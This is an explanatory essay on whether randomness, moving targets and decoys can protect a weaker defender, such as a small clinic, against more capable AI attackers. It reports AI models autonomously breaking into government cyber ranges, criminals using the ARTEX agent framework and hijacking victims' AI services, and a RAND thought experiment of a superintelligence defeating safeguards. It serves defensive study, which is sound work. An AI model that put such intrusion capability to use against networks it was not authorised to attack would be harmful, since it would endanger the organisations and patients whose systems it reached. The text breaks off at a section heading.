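# Can weaker defenders stay secure against more capable AI attackers through unpredictability?

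## Unpredictability as a defence, and the attackers it now faces

In computer security, a defence by unpredictability leaves an attacker unsure of some fact it needs, such as where a server sits on the network, which of several servers is real, or what software a machine runs. Passwords and encryption keys are the most familiar examples. Defenders have also applied the idea to whole networks by changing them faster than an intruder can study them, planting decoys, and making machines differ so that the same attack does not work on all of them. The value of these measures became a more pressing question in 2026, when AI systems began to carry out complete break-ins with little or no human help.

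Suppose a clinic has twenty computers, one of which holds the patient records, and a single technician to look after them. The technician sets the records server to move every hour to a new network address, chosen at random from 65,536 possibilities. If an intruder finds the server at 10:05, that address is useless by 11:00. This is an example of moving target defence, which means repeatedly changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Engineers measure the uncertainty in such a secret, called entropy, in bits. Each added bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so a random choice among 65,536 addresses has 16 bits of entropy.

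The clinic does not keep the benefit of all 16 for long, because a scanning program can try every address in minutes. The receptionists' computers also need a way to find the server, and an intruder who controls one of them can find it the same way. Unpredictability is therefore the uncertainty an attacker still has about a fact it needs, after using everything it can observe or infer. Hourly address changes may create a good deal of uncertainty for an outsider but almost none for someone using a reception computer.

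The technician might also set up five fake records servers and fill them with invented patients. These are decoys, which are fake machines, accounts, files or pages that no legitimate user needs, so any visit to one is suspicious. A decoy system is also called a honeypot. A fake password in a document, called a honeytoken or canary, works the same way, because only an intruder who has been reading the files has a reason to try it. Using such fakes to give an attacker false information, in order to detect, delay or divert it, is called deception. A decoy can work even if it fools the intruder only briefly, since one touch can be enough to raise an alarm, provided someone is monitoring the alarms.

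Diversity means the clinic's machines differ from one another. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into runnable software, can produce many versions of one program that behave alike but arrange their code and memory differently. An attack built for one version tends to fail on the others. This does little to protect the first machine an intruder attacks, but it limits how far the same attack can spread. However, if the clinic gets its variety by running three operating systems, the technician has three sets of flaws to patch, and an intruder who needs only one way in may have an easier time breaking in.

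The clinic can replace a leaked secret value more easily than a leaked secret method. The current address of the records server is a value, like a key. If it leaks, the technician draws another, and knowing the old one doesn't help the intruder find the new one. Shuffling addresses every hour and buying decoys from a particular vendor are methods. Methods leak through manuals, sales brochures, former employees and published research, and replacing one can take months. Cryptographers therefore assume that the enemy knows the method, and rely only on keeping the value secret. Decoys fit that rule badly because, although the clinic can choose at random which of the six servers is real, whether a fake is convincing depends on how its maker built it. An attacker that learns to recognise one vendor's fakes has learned something about the network of every customer of that vendor.

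### What "weaker" and "secure" mean

The clinic has less skill, speed and computing power than its attacker, and buying a good AI model would close only part of the gap. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Liability for mistakes is one likely reason. If the clinic's own agent crashes a server, the clinic loses access to its patient records, whereas an attacker whose agent does the same loses only an afternoon's work.

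The clinic's advantage is that it controls its own network. It can add, move or unplug anything on it, and it knows which server is real because it put it there. The attacker has to find out what is on the network, and which server is real, by looking. The clinic's advantage does not automatically shrink as the attacker gets cleverer, but it does shrink if the clinic loses track of its own equipment.

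In the strict sense, a system is secure if nobody gets in. A looser sense allows a breach if the defender catches it before serious harm. In an economic sense, a system is secure if an attacker could break in but would spend more than it gained, and so goes elsewhere. A measure that only slows the intruder fails the strict standard, but it can still save the clinic if the technician uses the extra hours to cut the connection, or if the attacker pays by the hour and has easier targets. Easier targets may draw away a criminal gang, but not an intelligence service that wants one particular patient's file.

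### How an intrusion proceeds

A break-in usually takes many steps. The attacker first surveys the target (reconnaissance), then gains a foothold on one machine through a software flaw or a stolen password. From there it tries to gain administrator privileges and move sideways to other machines, until it reaches what it came for and copies, alters or locks it. The attacker needs facts about the network at each stage, and unpredictability can interfere wherever it withholds one. Changing addresses can hinder reconnaissance and sideways movement, diversity mostly hinders sideways movement, and defenders can place decoys at any stage.

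The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a small, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

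### What AI attackers can do now

AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run, without human help. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its protections included a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software that watches each machine for malicious activity. The models started with a network connection, no login, and the sole objective of gaining administrative control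 of the research division's Windows systems.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. AISI watched the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had seen none of this on its earlier ranges.

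Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results do not measure what a member of the public could get them to do. It had also disabled a Windows feature that protects login credentials, because the feature clashed with the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the runs are better evidence about the later stages of an intrusion than about entry. In other respects, Zero Energy was probably harder to attack than most real networks, because it had no real users to make mistakes and no forgotten old equipment.

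The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on narrower problems. Its FrontierCyber suite sets concrete objectives against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws; CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry a multi-stage operation through; and a set of short tasks isolates single skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

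| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty grades are predictions, which may be why both models did better on Hard than on Medium. During the testing, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days (previously unreported flaws), including one in a widely deployed database system. Irregular nonetheless recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is slightly at odds with Zero Energy. One possible explanation is that a network has many connections between its parts, and an attacker can exploit a badly configured one, as with the router,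 even where each product is sound.

Criminals and spies already use AI agents to break into systems. ARTEX, an open-source framework released in the summer of 2026, turns almost any language model into an attacker. The operator types in a goal, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) dates its use by financially motivated and espionage groups to late August. The developer later withdrew it, but copies still circulate. In November, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the framework, 1,608 of them live and open to the internet. An FBI alert that month listed finance, government, energy and healthcare among the targets. It found that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, as quoted in Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating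 cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). As recently as March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) had described attacks by AI agents as early experiments, not yet seen at scale.

ARTEX, as criminals now run it, still differs from the opponent in Zero Energy. The FBI found that cheap Chinese models, mostly from the DeepSeek Flash family, drive most of the attacker-controlled copies it examined. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it added that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So ordinary hardening, meaning patching flaws and closing leaks, should stop many of these attacks. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an intruder whose AI agents tried to plant backdoors in a victim's configuration files and failed because a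 fixed, predictable rule controlled changes to those files. But defenders know least about the systems that get the least attention, such as supplier portals, legacy services and applications that business units set up for themselves, and the FBI noted that ARTEX is good at finding these.

Attempts cost so little that the economic kind of security is hard to achieve. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's figures for one long attempt on a cyber range: about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, roughly $46 with the freely downloadable GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and a real attacker has other costs. But a defence that made the median Zero Energy run ten times as expensive would only raise its price to $1,680, which would hardly deter anyone hoping to extort money from a clinic.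 Some attackers also run AI at someone else's expense. The intruder that Unit 42 described ran further operations on the victim's own AI service, and Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, which they then used to search for more keys.

### Why the missing defenders matter

No security team monitored Zero Energy, and no person or AI responded to alarms. The range therefore tested security only in the strict sense of whether anyone could get in at all. The protections Zorz lists are also hardening measures, and none moves a target or plants a decoy. The runs are strong evidence that careful hardening does not stop the best models when nobody is monitoring the network, but they provide little evidence about a network whose owner also monitors it, changes it and plants decoys.

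An empty network also changes which attack strategies work best. AISI noted in April that models on its ranges suffer no penalty for actions that would set off alerts, so they can try every possible route. On a network with a few decoys and someone to respond to alerts, trying every route would quickly get an attacker caught. Irregular's evasion scores are weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra's stealth has not improved along with its other skills, since they come from one firm's set of short tasks.

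Defenders have little time to catch an intruder. A run of the median length, 15.4 hours, can start and finish between a technician leaving at five and returning at nine the next morning. The fastest ARTEX intrusions take no longer than a long meeting. According to the FBI, ARTEX makes enough noise to trip sensors but moves too fast for defenders to keep up, which suggests that its victims often have more trouble responding to intrusions than detecting them. For roughly this reason, Roh and colleagues have built decoys that automatically divert a detected attacker.

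People who accept this picture of the attacker still disagree about what unpredictability can do against it. Some hold that a truly random secret is safe from any opponent, because no amount of skill helps in guessing it. Others expect decoys only to catch an intruder or delay it until somebody acts, not to keep it out. Sceptics answer that a stronger attacker will find a route that doesn't depend on knowing what the defender has hidden.

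## The view that true randomness holds against any opponent

Skill doesn't help an attacker predict a fair coin toss, because there is no pattern to work out. Even someone who knows everything about the previous thousand tosses will call the next one correctly only half the time. People who trust randomness as a defence therefore want the defender to identify the decisions that an attacker gains by predicting, and to make them at random with the right probabilities. For those decisions, the attacker's greater skill should then make no difference. Game theory provides a proof of this and a method for finding the probabilities.

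### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the coins match, the attacker wins £1 from the defender, and if they differ, the defender wins £1. A defender who alternates between heads and tails starts losing as soon as the attacker spots the pattern. A defender who randomly plays heads 60% of the time has no pattern to spot, but an attacker who always plays heads will win an average of 60 rounds in 100 and lose 40, a profit of 20p a round. If the defender randomly plays heads exactly 50% of the time, the attacker wins half the rounds on average whatever it does, so its average profit is zero.

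Choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities is a mixed strategy. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that such strategies offer a guarantee in every two-player game with finitely many actions in which one side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Let p stand for the defender's probabilities, q for the attacker's, and L(p, q) for the defender's average loss when the two meet. His minimax theorem is:

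min over p of [max over q of L(p, q)] = max over q of [min over p of L(p, q)] = v

On the left, the defender commits to p first, and the attacker studies p and picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the attacker commits first. By the theorem, going second gives no advantage once both sides choose their probabilities well. The number v is called the value of the game. A defender with the right p can publish it and still lose no more than v on average.

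The guarantee does not depend on the attacker's intelligence because, with the right p, no action the attacker can take makes the defender lose more than v on average. However the attacker decides, it takes one of those actions or mixes several, and an average of losses no larger than v is also no larger than v. This requires the attacker to choose before it learns the result of the defender's random draw.

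### A guard with two sites to watch

Suppose the clinic's technician can watch only one of two servers each night, either the one holding patient records or the one running billing. Losing the patient records would cost the clinic £300,000, and losing the billing system would cost £100,000. An intruder attacks one server a night. If the technician is watching that server, the attack fails and costs the clinic nothing; otherwise it succeeds.

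Let p be the probability that the technician watches the records. An attack on the records then costs the clinic 300(1 − p) on average, in thousands of pounds, and an attack on billing costs 100p. The intruder will pick whichever is larger. Raising p shrinks the first and increases the second, so the technician does best where they are equal:

300(1 − p) = 100p, which gives p = 3/4 and an average loss of 75.

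For any two sites worth A and B, the same steps give p = A/(A + B) and a remaining loss of AB/(A + B).

| Technician's policy | Intruder's best target | Average loss (£000) |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the records every night | Billing | 100 |
| Toss a fair coin each night | Records | 150 |
| Watch the records with probability 3/4 | Either | 75 |

The fair coin does worse than the completely predictable guard because it leaves the more valuable server unwatched too often. Randomness protects the clinic only if the probabilities fit the values of the servers. The technician can't reduce the average loss below 75, because an intruder that attacks the records with probability 1/4 and billing with probability 3/4 inflicts that loss whichever server the technician watches.

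The clinic doesn't need to know what the intruder wants, because the technician used only the clinic's own losses to choose p, setting it so that both attacks cause the same average loss. That average is still 75 if the intruder cares only about billing data, or only about one patient's file.

Researchers study larger versions of this problem as Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. In *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015), the attacker also sees where the guard is at each moment, but still cannot predict the guard's next random move. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) cites two applications of Stackelberg games to physical security, at Los Angeles airport and in patrols of the port of Boston.

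### Cepheus

Poker is a harder test, because players hide their cards and must sometimes bluff. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that in 2015 came very close to unbeatable play in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. That game has about 319 trillion decision points. Cepheus learned by playing against itself. On each pass through the game, it calculated how much better each alternative action would have done, and gave more probability to the actions that would have improved its result the most. The computation ran for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

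The researchers measured Cepheus's exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent best designed to beat it. Cepheus's was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the game's unit of stakes) per hand. If an opponent played the ideal counter-strategy without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, Cepheus would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing ahead. The team put the strategy on a website where anyone could inspect it.

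The earlier poker programs are at least as instructive for a defender. Bowling and colleagues compared how much each one lost to Cepheus in ordinary play with how much a perfectly tailored opponent could have taken from it. Losses are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to its worst-case opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
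| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

For scale, a professional hopes to win about 50 from a weaker player. Polaris narrowly won a match against human professionals in 2008, although the right opponent could have taken several times that much from it. The 2009 version of Hyperborean played better in matches than its predecessor but was much easier to exploit. A security team that judges its defences by the attacks they have survived could overestimate them in the same way, since those attackers may not have looked for the weakness that matters.

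### When randomness helps at all

Randomness has no power of its own. Someone who has forgotten a four-digit code and tries every possibility in order will need about 5,000 attempts on average and never more than 10,000. Someone who guesses at random, without keeping track, will need 10,000 on average and may go on much longer. Most problems are like this. If a random method beats a fixed one, the fixed one was doing something foolish, and whoever can see the mistake can usually design a better fixed method. (Sometimes working out the better method costs more than it saves, and then random guessing is a reasonable shortcut.)

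Randomising a choice helps only against an opponent that would otherwise predict it. Any fixed rule, however clever, gives such an opponent a pattern to learn, and a random draw removes that pattern. A defender therefore gains nothing by randomising decisions that no attacker responds to, such as the order of routine updates on machines that are all offline.

Randomising can also work less well than studying the enemy. If every intruder this year has gone for the patient records, a technician who watches the records every night loses nothing, while the ideal random guard still loses 75 a night. That advantage lasts until an intruder notices the habit and switches to billing. The models that broke into Zero Energy would probably detect it, though a criminal running ARTEX with a cheap model may never notice. Random guarding limits the clinic's losses against an adaptive attacker (one that learns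 the defence and changes its method to suit), but it does worse against attackers that don't adapt.

### Limits that bind a superintelligence

The proof covers decisions inside a game. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, a US research organisation, make a broader argument. They propose that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would have to obey three kinds of limits. Some computations take too many steps to finish, some information isn't present in what an eavesdropper can see, and an AI can change the physical world only by physical means. Engineers could build on these limits as they now build on the mathematics of encryption. They would start with basic components that rest on a limit, combine them into protocols, and add working practices that keep the protocols usable. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer this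 as a hypothesis to formalise and test.

In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. AIvan becomes steadily more capable, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add protections in response. They move their keys offline, shield the equipment against radio leakage, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a key of truly random symbols that is as long as the message.

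A one-time pad works by simple addition. Suppose Alice wants to send the code 4071 and the pad reads 8265. She adds the digits in pairs and drops any tens, which gives 2236, and Bob subtracts the pad to recover the code. AIvan sees only 2236. For each of the 10,000 possible codes, exactly one pad would have produced 2236, and all pads were equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing about the code. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that this secrecy is perfect. Other forms of encryption depend on the attacker being unable to do a very long calculation, but no calculation would help AIvan here, because trying every pad would yield every possible code, with no way to tell which was right.

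The pad is secure only if Alice and Bob exchange it safely beforehand, keep it secret, and never use it twice. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same pad, AIvan can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the messages. Pads failed in use during the Second World War despite their theoretical security, as *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* notes.

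Critics of the RAND argument reply that human attackers already get past most of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear centrifuges on a network cut off from the internet. Shielded rooms and ciphers don't help if someone inside can be persuaded to carry the information out or hand over the key. Limiting how much data an AI can send may not help much, since even a short message can do great harm. The critics add that evaluating and re-evaluating safeguards across a country's infrastructure could take years, and AI may progress too quickly to allow that.

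These objections weaken some parts of the argument more than others. Stuxnet is evidence against relying on isolation, but it doesn't affect the mathematics of random keys, and nobody has guessed a properly made one-time pad. But institutions care whether their secrets get out, and tricking an employee into revealing a key exposes those secrets just as guessing it would.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is an uncertain method that risks exposing the attacker, and that institutions can split a secret among several people or require several approvals. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading any one person, and three had to agree, its chance would fall to 1 in 1,000, provided each decision was independent. But a forged order from the director might convince all three at once, in which case the second and third approvals would add very little security.

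Their more general answer is that they never promised invulnerability. Layers of protection force an attacker to spend time, computing power and energy, and make it more likely that somebody notices the attack. This is a reasonable reply, but it concedes that the one-time pad's security against any opponent does not extend to the system around it. That system only delays and exposes the attacker, so its success depends on how well people respond.

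### Whether the modelled game is the real one

The game-theoretic proof has the same gap. Von Neumann's guarantee covers only the actions in the model. The technician's calculation included only two moves for the intruder, attacking the records or attacking billing. If the intruder can also steal the backup tapes, the average loss of 75 no longer applies, however random the guard is.

*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviewed 80 technical papers that apply game theory to computer security and found that the models almost always assume that the attackers' number, actions and aims are known. For stealthy, well-resourced intruders, it called assuming a known set of actions "fundamentally incompatible" with the problem. It considered the assumption more reasonable where attackers use only publicly disclosed flaws, because a scanner can list those. AI attackers can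 now find unreported flaws themselves, so that condition holds less often. A defender may also miss a route through a network it built, as AISI did with Zero Energy's misconfigured router.

Many models also need numbers that no defender has. In a standard example that Collins and colleagues reproduce, an intrusion detection system must decide whether to raise an alarm. The defender loses 1 for any alarm, true or false, and 5 for a missed attack. The attacker gains 5 from a missed attack and loses 1 if caught. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the system raises the alarm with probability 5/6. That probability depends only on the attacker's payoffs. If a missed attack were worth 20 to the attacker, it would be 20/21. A defender who won't guess the attacker's payoffs can still find the policy with the best worst case, but here that policy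 is to raise the alarm constantly, which is useless in practice. Collins and colleagues point out that such values are arbitrary, and report that, to their knowledge, practitioners scarcely use game theory.

Poker suits the theory unusually well because its rules list every legal move, but the near-solution still took 900 core-years of computing. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) models an attacker who chooses the time, place and duration of its attack, and finding the best random patrol is already a difficult optimisation problem in general. The theory fits a hospital network less well than poker, because the network changes weekly and no rules list every move an attacker can make.

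A more capable attacker can also change the game without predicting anything. Suppose the technician checks one server an hour, and a break-in takes long enough to span two checks. The technician can then catch every attack by alternating between the servers, even if the intruder knows the schedule. If a faster intruder can finish between two checks, the technician is back to the original problem, with an average loss of 75. The intruder's speed alone raises the value of the game from 0 to 75, and the theorem does not protect against that.

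Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Against the ideal guard, an attack on the records succeeds with probability 1/4. An intruder that can try again every night without penalty has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten nights. The guarantee limits the average loss per attempt, and AI has made repeated attempts easy. To benefit from the guarantee over many nights, the clinic has to penalize failed attempts, for instance by locking the intruder out after the first one.

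### Keeping the draw secret

The technician can publish the probabilities but must keep each night's choice secret. If the intruder can see the rota before it attacks, it will always hit the unwatched server. With p at 3/4, the clinic then loses 100 on three nights in four and 300 on the fourth, an average of 150. That is double the loss without the leak, and more than the clinic would lose if the technician watched the records every night and said so.

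Occasional leaks do proportionally less damage. If the intruder learns the choice on a fraction f of nights, the average loss is 75(1 + f), which reaches 100 when f is one third. Beyond that point, the technician does better by always watching the records than by randomising.

A draw can leak in many ordinary ways. The rota may sit in a shared calendar, or the intruder may already control the computer that makes the draw. Staff who choose "at random" in their heads tend to fall into habits. Most software stretches a short random secret into a long random-looking sequence, whose unpredictability depends on the secret and on how hard the calculation is to reverse. Some draws have to be shared to be useful, like the server address that the clinic's reception computers need. In these cases a better hacker has an advantage over the random guard, because stealing the answer, unlike guessing it,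 depends on skill.

### Guaranteed results can be bad ones

A guarantee can also hold against any opponent and still give little protection. If the technician can watch only one of twenty equally valuable machines, the best strategy is to choose each with probability 1/20, and 19 in 20 attacks will still succeed. Similarly, Bowling and colleagues showed that the dealer in poker has an advantage of about 88 to 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so a perfect player who never dealt would lose over time to a perfect player who always did.

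Unpredictability helps least when one asset matters far more than the rest. Choosing at random saves the technician B²/(A + B) compared with always watching the more valuable server. With values of 300 and 100, the saving is 25. If the records were worth 900, the saving would fall to 10, because the technician would be watching them nine nights in ten anyway.

The clinic can often gain more by strengthening its defences or adding staff than by randomising perfectly. If hardening the billing system halved the damage from an attack there, to 50, the technician could watch the records with probability 6/7 and cut the average loss from 75 to about 43. A second person watching the other server would cut it to zero. *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to patrols. It assumes an omniscient adversary, lets the strength of the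 defences vary from site to site, and develops methods for placing those defences to complement the random patrol.

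## The view that decoys need only catch or delay the attacker

A random guard stops only the attacks it happens to meet. People who favour deception accept that a skilled intruder will sometimes get into the clinic's network, and want to find out in time to respond. The technician can do this without predicting the intruder's moves or matching its skill. If somebody tries to log in to one of the five fake records servers, the technician knows there is an intruder and which machine it is using. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, argues that slowing intruders down is worthwhile even if defenders can't keep them all out, because it gives defenders time to find them. Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys, makes a similar case for using them against AI agents, and adds that false leads make an attack more expensive.

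### How the fakes work

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) divides a trap into a decoy, which the intruder interacts with, and a captor, which logs the contact and raises the alarm. The simplest decoy machine answers a network scan much as a real computer would but runs no real services, so any attempt to log in fails and triggers an alert. One computer can imitate dozens of these decoys. More elaborate honeypots let the intruder in and give it a working system to explore while the defenders study its methods. Ferguson-Walter thinks these cost too much for many organisations to build and maintain, and recommends cheap decoys and honeytokens as an early warning.

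A technician can put a honeytoken, such as a fake database password, on a real reception computer. Trying the password sets off an alarm, even if the intruder copies it and tries it a week later from somewhere else. If each computer has its own fake password, the technician also learns which computer the intruder has read.

Defenders can give intruders false information without setting up a fake machine or account. A web server can report that it runs an old version of its software with a well-known flaw, so that the intruder wastes time on attacks that cannot work. In *The Moonraker Study* (2020), software intercepted some of the commands that participants typed and returned prepared answers. Fewer participants stole the data they were after, and those who succeeded took longer. Defenders can also disguise real systems, for example by making the records server look like a printer.

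Decoys should also produce far fewer false alarms than an ordinary detector, which has to judge whether unusual behaviour is hostile. If the detector wrongly flags one in every 1,000 connections, and the clinic makes 100,000 connections a day, the technician gets 100 false alarms daily and will soon stop reading them. In *Evaluation of Deception-Based Web Attacks Detection*, Han, Kheir and Balzarotti describe a very low false-alarm rate as a popular argument for deception. Keeping the rate low takes some upkeep, since the clinic's own backup or inventory software may contact every machine on the network, including the decoys. AI assistants are a new source of false alarms. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) observed a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key but used a planted one instead, and lost its access.

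### The odds of touching a real machine

Suppose a network has r real machines and d decoys, and the intruder cannot tell them apart. The first machine it touches is real with probability

r / (r + d).

If an intruder picks at random among 10 real machines and 90 decoys, the chance that the first machine it touches is real is 10%. The chance that the first two are both real is 10/100 × 9/99, or about 0.9%. An intruder that wants one particular machine has a 1 in 91 chance of reaching it before touching any decoy. At the clinic, which has one records server and five fakes, the intruder has a 1 in 6 chance of avoiding the alarm.

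Extra decoys bring diminishing returns. Another 90 would lower the intruder's chance of starting with a real machine only from 10% to about 5%. The quality of the decoys matters more, because the intruder can ignore any it recognises. If it can rule out 80 of the original 90, its chance of starting with a real machine rises to 50%.

The formula also assumes that the intruder chooses blindly, but an intruder that controls a reception computer that connects to the real server doesn't have to. Defenders therefore try to put bait where an intruder has to look, such as among the saved passwords on the reception computer.

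### The race after the alarm

An alarm helps only if the defender acts on it before the intruder finishes. Let T be the time the intruder needs to reach its goal, t the time at which it first touches a decoy, and R the time the defender takes to notice the alert, decide what to do and cut the intruder off. The defender wins if

t + R < T.

Suppose an intruder takes over a reception computer and needs three hours to copy the patient records. If it touches a decoy after 30 minutes, it has two and a half hours of work left. An intruder ten times as fast would touch the decoy after three minutes and have 15 minutes of work left.

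| Clinic's response | Time from alert to cut-off | Three-hour attacker | Attacker ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician reads the alert at 09:00 | About 14.5 hours | Too late | Too late |
| On-call technician disconnects the network | 1 hour | 90 minutes to spare | 45 minutes too late |
| Automatic cut-off | 1 second | In time | In time |

Decoys can also increase T. If the intruder tries the clinic's six servers one at a time in random order, it will meet two and a half decoys on average before the real one. At 20 minutes each, they delay it by 50 minutes. They delay the faster attacker by only five minutes, and one that attacks all six servers at once by almost no time. But attacking all six is certain to set off an alarm, so an attacker's speed matters less for catching it than for delaying it, provided the response is fast enough.

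Real attackers already move too fast for many human responses. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine, and the fastest took 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). Yet *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026) reports that the median intruder in the breaches Mandiant investigated went undiscovered for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. A decoy alert in the first hour would be a large improvement, even if defenders responded slowly.

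Automatic responses can be much faster. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, the system blocked a client's requests within 303 milliseconds of its login to a honeypot, while a legitimate client continued to work normally. This was a single measurement on a small test system, but it is far less than 27 seconds. A mistaken cut-off could stop the clinic's doctors from reading patient records, so Ghifiardi favours narrow, reversible measures, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes.

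### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the largest experiment on human attackers, run in 2017 with more than 130 professional red-teamers, who attack networks so that the owners can find the weaknesses. Some participants faced decoys and others did not, and the researchers warned some people in each group that there might be deception. Everyone had a day to explore and attack a simulated company network with 25 real Windows and 25 real Linux machines. For those facing decoys, the researchers added 50 fake machines, which answered scans but could not be broken into.

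Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results from 123 participants. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The first alert came after about 21 minutes on average without a warning and 12 minutes with one. Where decoys were present, 52% of the commands that included a target's address were directed at a decoy.

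The table shows two measures of how far each group got. EternalBlue is an attack on a Windows flaw that the organisers had left unpatched on several machines.

| Group | People | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, per person | People who took valuable files | Files taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 9 | 180 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4 | 63 |
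| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 4 | 60 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 2 | 31 |

Decoys significantly reduced the EternalBlue attacks. The difference in stolen files just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and a few people stole most of the files. The researchers compared the groups on many measures, and several differences only just reached significance, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

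Warning people without planting any decoys had no statistically significant effect on their progress. Some later papers report otherwise. For example, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) write in *Rouxii* that the warning alone slowed attackers down. The warning may have been too vague to matter, since it said only, "There may be deception on the network." People who received it rated their belief that deception was present at an average of 3.21 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Real decoys raised the average from 2.19 to 3.60.

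Combining the warning with decoys seemed to work best. Participants who got both aimed attacks at twice as many decoys as those who got decoys without a warning, and set off about 60% more alerts. Some apparently went looking for the deception. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. The researchers think this is because the warned participants made less progress, but they may also have become more careful.

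The experiment is stronger evidence for detection than for successful defence. A single packet sent to a decoy counted as an alert, and most people begin by scanning the whole network, so they were almost certain to trigger one. No defenders were on duty, so the experiment didn't test whether they could respond to an alert in time, and participants had little reason to avoid detection. Participants also had one day for work that usually takes a week or more. Adding 50 decoys doubled the number of machines to examine, which would have slowed people down even if the decoys fooled no one, although decoys would have the same effect on a real network.

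### Honeyquest

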